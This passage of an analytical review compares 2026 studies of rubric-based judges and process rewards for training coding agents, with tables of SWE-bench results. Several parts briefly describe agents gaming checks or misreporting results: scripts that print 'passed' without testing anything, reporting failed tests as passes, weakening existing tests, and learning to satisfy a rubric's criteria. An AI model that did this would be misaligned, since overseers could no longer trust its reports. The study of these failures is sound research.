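| Rigour | 0.15 | Precise assertions about values, types and structures |
| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | Tests that a wrong or partial patch would fail |
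| Regression guard | 0.12 | Deliberately running the project's relevant existing tests |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | Acting on failures and submitting only after the tests pass |

The reward is the weighted average, so checking accounts for 0.85 of it. Each grade can take eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, although the prompt describes a 10-level scale. Only 0, 0.5 and 1 have anchors, so the judge must choose between grades such as 0.6 and 0.8 without a definition of either. For rigour, 0 means a script that prints "passed" without testing anything, and 0.5 means some real assertions mixed with loose checks.

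With these weights, the scores of two attempts can differ by as little as 0.001, which happens if one gets 0.1 more for fix quality and 0.1 less for discriminativeness. If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, group standardisation can magnify even a gap that small.

When the correct patch and the names of the hidden tests are available, the judge receives them. It may use them only to grade relevance, coverage and discriminativeness. It must not require the agent's edit to match the correct patch, or penalise the agent for not running tests it had no access to.

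The judge must also not lower a grade just because an error message appears. An agent that reproduces a bug causes errors on purpose, and ordinary exploration causes many more. The judge is prompted to penalise only a bad response to the evidence, such as ignoring a failed test, describing it as a pass or submitting anyway. This matters because the middle of long tool outputs is cut before they reach the judge, so an error often appears without its full context.

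### How much the process reward added

While Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with this reward, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%, and the judge's average score rose to 0.76. The peak is the best point on a noisy curve, and the final result, averaged over three evaluations, is slightly lower. The parallel rise in the two measures doesn't show that the process reward caused the improvement. Checking helps an agent pass tests, so an agent trained on test results alone might also learn to check its work. Judge scores for such an agent would help to settle this.

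| Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Distillation alone | 66.1% |
| Test results with balanced sampling | 69.1% |
| Test results with distillation | 69.3% |
| Process reward | 69.7% |
| Process reward, best of six attempts | 73.0% |

Distillation compares the agent's output with a larger model's, token by token, and rewards the agent for matching it. With balanced sampling, the agent attempts each issue 16 times and is trained on eight of those attempts. Three to five of the eight are passes if enough passes and failures are available. The distillation runs did not use balanced sampling. The last row adds a separate model that picks one of six finished attempts, so its 3.3 points come from selection rather than further training.

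No pair of runs differs only in the process reward. If the process-reward run also used balanced sampling, the reward added 0.6 points, or three issues, which could easily be chance. If it didn't, its 8.3-point gain over the untrained model includes whatever plain reinforcement learning on test results would have achieved, and the table has no run with that training alone. The two methods also overlap, because balanced sampling reduces the number of groups in which every attempt fails, and a process reward can help most in those groups.

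### Combining the grades with the test result

With these weights, which agent ranks higher can depend on how much the process score counts towards the total. Suppose one agent writes a correct, minimal fix and submits it without any checks. It gets full marks for fix quality and 0 for everything else, so its process score is 0.15. Another agent writes a useless patch and an excellent set of tests, sees the tests fail and submits anyway. It loses all its marks for fix quality and verification integrity but can still score 0.71. If passing the hidden tests adds 1 to the total, the first agent leads by 1.15 to 0.71. If the process score also counted double, the second agent would lead by 1.42 to 1.30.

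Peng and colleagues present the process score as an addition to the test result, but their account of it gives no formula for combining the two. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, do give one, and it prevents this reversal. With $e=1$ for an attempt that passes the tests, $e=0$ for one that fails, and a process score $s$ between 0 and 1, their reward is equivalent to

$$R=\gamma e+(1-\gamma)s,\qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1$$

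A failed attempt can earn at most $1-\gamma$ and a successful one earns at least $\gamma$, so every success outscores every failure. The process score only ranks attempts that had the same test result. Here is a group of four under two values of $\gamma$:

| Tests | Process score | Reward, γ = 0.6 | Advantage, γ = 0.6 | Advantage, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 0.96 | +1.29 | +1.06 |
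| Pass | 0.3 | 0.72 | +0.59 | +0.93 |
| Fail | 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.59 | −0.93 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.08 | −1.29 | −1.06 |

A larger $\gamma$ reduces the influence of the process score only in groups with both successes and failures. If all four attempts had failed, group standardisation would cancel the factor $1-\gamma$, and the advantages would be +1.15, −0.82, +0.82 and −1.15 for any $\gamma$. So in groups without a success, only the judge's scores determine what training reinforces.

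### Criteria written for each issue

Han and colleagues write a new rubric for every issue. Its weighted criteria can cover which files or functions the agent should look at, what kind of edit it should make, whether it should avoid repeating useless tests, and how many steps are reasonable. To produce the process score, they have a frozen judge compare pairs of trajectories under these rubrics, then train a separate reward model to predict the judge's preferences. In some pairs only one attempt passed the tests, while in others the judge decides which of two plausible attempts worked better. The reward model gives each finished trajectory a single score rather than grading each step.

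Their ablation isolates the effect of the reward, which the Orchard results can't do. It compares two training runs that started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one using test results as the reward and the other using the combined formula.

| Training | 4B agent | 30B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then test results only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Then test results and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |

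The rubric added 2.7 points for the smaller agent and 2.4 for the larger one, or about 12 to 14 more issues solved. Both agents also used about 10% fewer tokens, as one would expect from criteria that penalise repetition and set a step budget. But training on test results alone had lowered the 4B agent's score, so with the combined reward it finished only 1.1 points above where it started.

Some of the gain may come from how the system manages the agent's memory. When a trajectory grows too long for the agent to read in full, the same reward model helps choose which earlier steps to keep, and a better choice could raise the success rate even if the reward had no effect. The larger agent achieved its highest result, 71.2%, by using the rubric during the test to choose each action from several candidates, so that result isn't evidence about training either.

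Most of the training issues were bugs that a language model had planted in 77 code repositories, in functions covered by the existing tests. The location of each planted bug is known, so it is relatively easy to write a criterion that names the right function. Real issues can have several valid fixes in different places, and such a criterion could penalise all but one.

### Grades that choose the training examples

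Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use fixed dimensions but don't turn the grades into a reward. Their judge guides the agent while it collects examples, and the agent then learns to imitate those examples. In one version, the agent proposes three or five possible actions at each step. The judge grades each action from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted dimensions:

- following a standard workflow, including running tests and reproducing the bug
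- gaining useful information
- making strategic progress
- avoiding errors and repetition

The agent carries out the action with the highest total. In the other version, the agent produces three different continuations of five or seven steps, and the judge compares them in pairs. The rubric for this version describes good and bad work on each dimension, but the descriptions are uneven. For error control, "good" means a trajectory with one minor error, which leaves flawless work undescribed. This probably does little harm, because the judge only has to say which of two continuations is better.

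Either way, an attempt enters the training set only if its final patch passes the tests. The baseline keeps successful attempts without guidance from the judge. Each method trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 examples.

| Training examples | Issues resolved | Attempts that ran tests | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 76.6% | – |
| Passed the tests, no judge | 36.6% | 81.7% | 35.2 |
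| Best of three actions | 39.3% | 86.9% | 34.3 |
| Best of five actions | 42.6% | 87.8% | 32.0 |
| Best of three seven-step segments | 40.2% | 89.6% | 33.8 |
| Best of three five-step segments | 40.5% | 87.1% | 33.8 |

All four guided versions beat the baseline, and the agents learned the habits the rubric describes. The largest gain, 6.0 points, is about twice the standard error if we treat the two evaluations as independent samples of 500 issues each. The differences among the three-candidate versions are too small to tell whether single actions or longer segments are easier to judge.

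It is less clear that the rubric caused the improvement. The judge also saw the correct patch, so it could steer the agent towards the right file regardless of the rubric. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the improved efficiency to this. A judge with the correct patch and no rubric would have been a useful extra baseline.

The method also worked with an agent that was stronger than its judge. After extra fine-tuning on attempts by Claude Opus 4, the agent resolved 48.0% of issues, whereas the judge model resolved 43% when it acted as an agent. Training on judge-guided successes raised the stronger agent's rate to 50.6%, while training on unguided ones lowered it to 46.8%. However, the judge was given the answer, so this doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one without it.

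### Choosing among finished patches

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use a rubric to pick an agent's best patch without training the agent. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the code and writes criteria for the issue under four fixed headings: the scope of the edit, agreement with the issue, integrity (for example, not weakening existing tests) and behaviour when the code runs. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then marks every criterion as met or unmet for each of 16 patches, and the method selects the patch with the highest weighted share of criteria met. The judge sees the patch but not the trajectory, so it grades the result rather than how the agent worked.

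| Choice among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By asking a judge whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a rubric for the issue | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the strongest alternative by 3.5 and 4.0 points, partly because Claude explored the code to write the criteria. When Claude wrote them from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. A criterion such as "Modifies the file that contains the HTML logic" is harder to grade than one that names the file and the class.

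Judges also grade specific criteria more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, and its verdict changed on 2% of them, compared with 9% of the criteria written by Qwen3-32B. The model that writes the rubrics also affects accuracy. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, rubrics by Qwen3-32B led to a success rate of about 43%, not far above random choice.

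Using these rubrics as a reward would carry some risks. Human developers' patches for the same issues all pass the tests but averaged only 0.82 under Claude's criteria, losing marks particularly for where and how much they edited. When a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 46% of the failed criteria as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix or repeated another criterion. An overly strict criterion doesn't affect the choice among 16 patches if they all fail it, but in training an agent could learn to satisfy it. The other 54% of failed criteria pointed to plausible faults that the tests had missed, such as an unhandled edge case, which a reward based on tests alone would never correct.

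### Comparing fixed dimensions with criteria for each issue

The two approaches cannot fairly be ranked by their headline figures of 69.7%, 63.5%, 54.2% and 42.6%, because the studies had different baselines and used the grades differently. The untrained or unselected agents scored between 28.0% and 61.4%. Two studies used the grades as a reward, another used them to collect examples, and the last used them to choose patches. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the code. Peng and colleagues tested one checkpoint in two such programs and got 64.3% and 62.1%, a gap nearly as large as the gains from the rubric in SWE-TRACE.

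The approaches also overlap. Two of the three judges with fixed dimensions or workflows received the correct patch, which shows what "relevant" or "strategic" means for each issue, and the criteria that Claude wrote all fall under four fixed headings.

The third fixed rubric, which had no access to the answer, appears in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). *Before the Rollout Ends* applied both approaches to eight attempts per issue by the same agents.

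| Choice among eight attempts | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B | Issues with a tie for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% | – |
| By fixed behavioural features | 58.4% | 62.0% | 1.4%, 1.4% |
| By a rubric for the issue | 62.8% | 65.6% | 57.2%, 88.8% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% | – |

The fixed features, which their developers had derived from human feedback, did no better than chance. The rubrics written for each issue with Raghavendra and colleagues' method did better, despite producing far more ties. A tie for first place is harmless if all the tied attempts are correct, and a scale that never produces one may just be ranking noise. But the gain with Qwen 3.6 27B was only 1.1 points, so the method helped these stronger agents much less than those in the original study.

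Yao and colleagues also trained an agent, Qwen 3.5 9B, using a judge that graded its unfinished attempts against rubrics written for each task. A stronger model wrote the rubrics beforehand by comparing earlier attempts whose test results it knew, and no tests ran during training. The agent resolved 51.6% of issues, while one trained on test results from complete attempts resolved 49.7%. Training with the rubrics used 52.7% fewer tokens. In preliminary experiments, a weaker model had adapted rubrics to the attempts without knowing their test results, and these rubrics did not match the test reward.

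In this experiment, fitting the criteria's weights to known test results raised the share of held-out pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 66.4% to 72.9%, so weights that a person or model picks by intuition may lose some of the signal. The method subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and it discards groups whose members the judge can barely tell apart. Both steps limit how much training magnifies small differences, which is a risk with Orchard's fine-grained average.

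Even so, the rubric reward and the test result agreed on only about 60% to 65% of pairs during training, where guessing would give 50%. The rubric may have rewarded useful habits that the tests don't detect. Or much of the improvement may not have depended on an accurate reward, as when Gandhi and colleagues' agent improved after training with random rewards. Training on the same issues with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.
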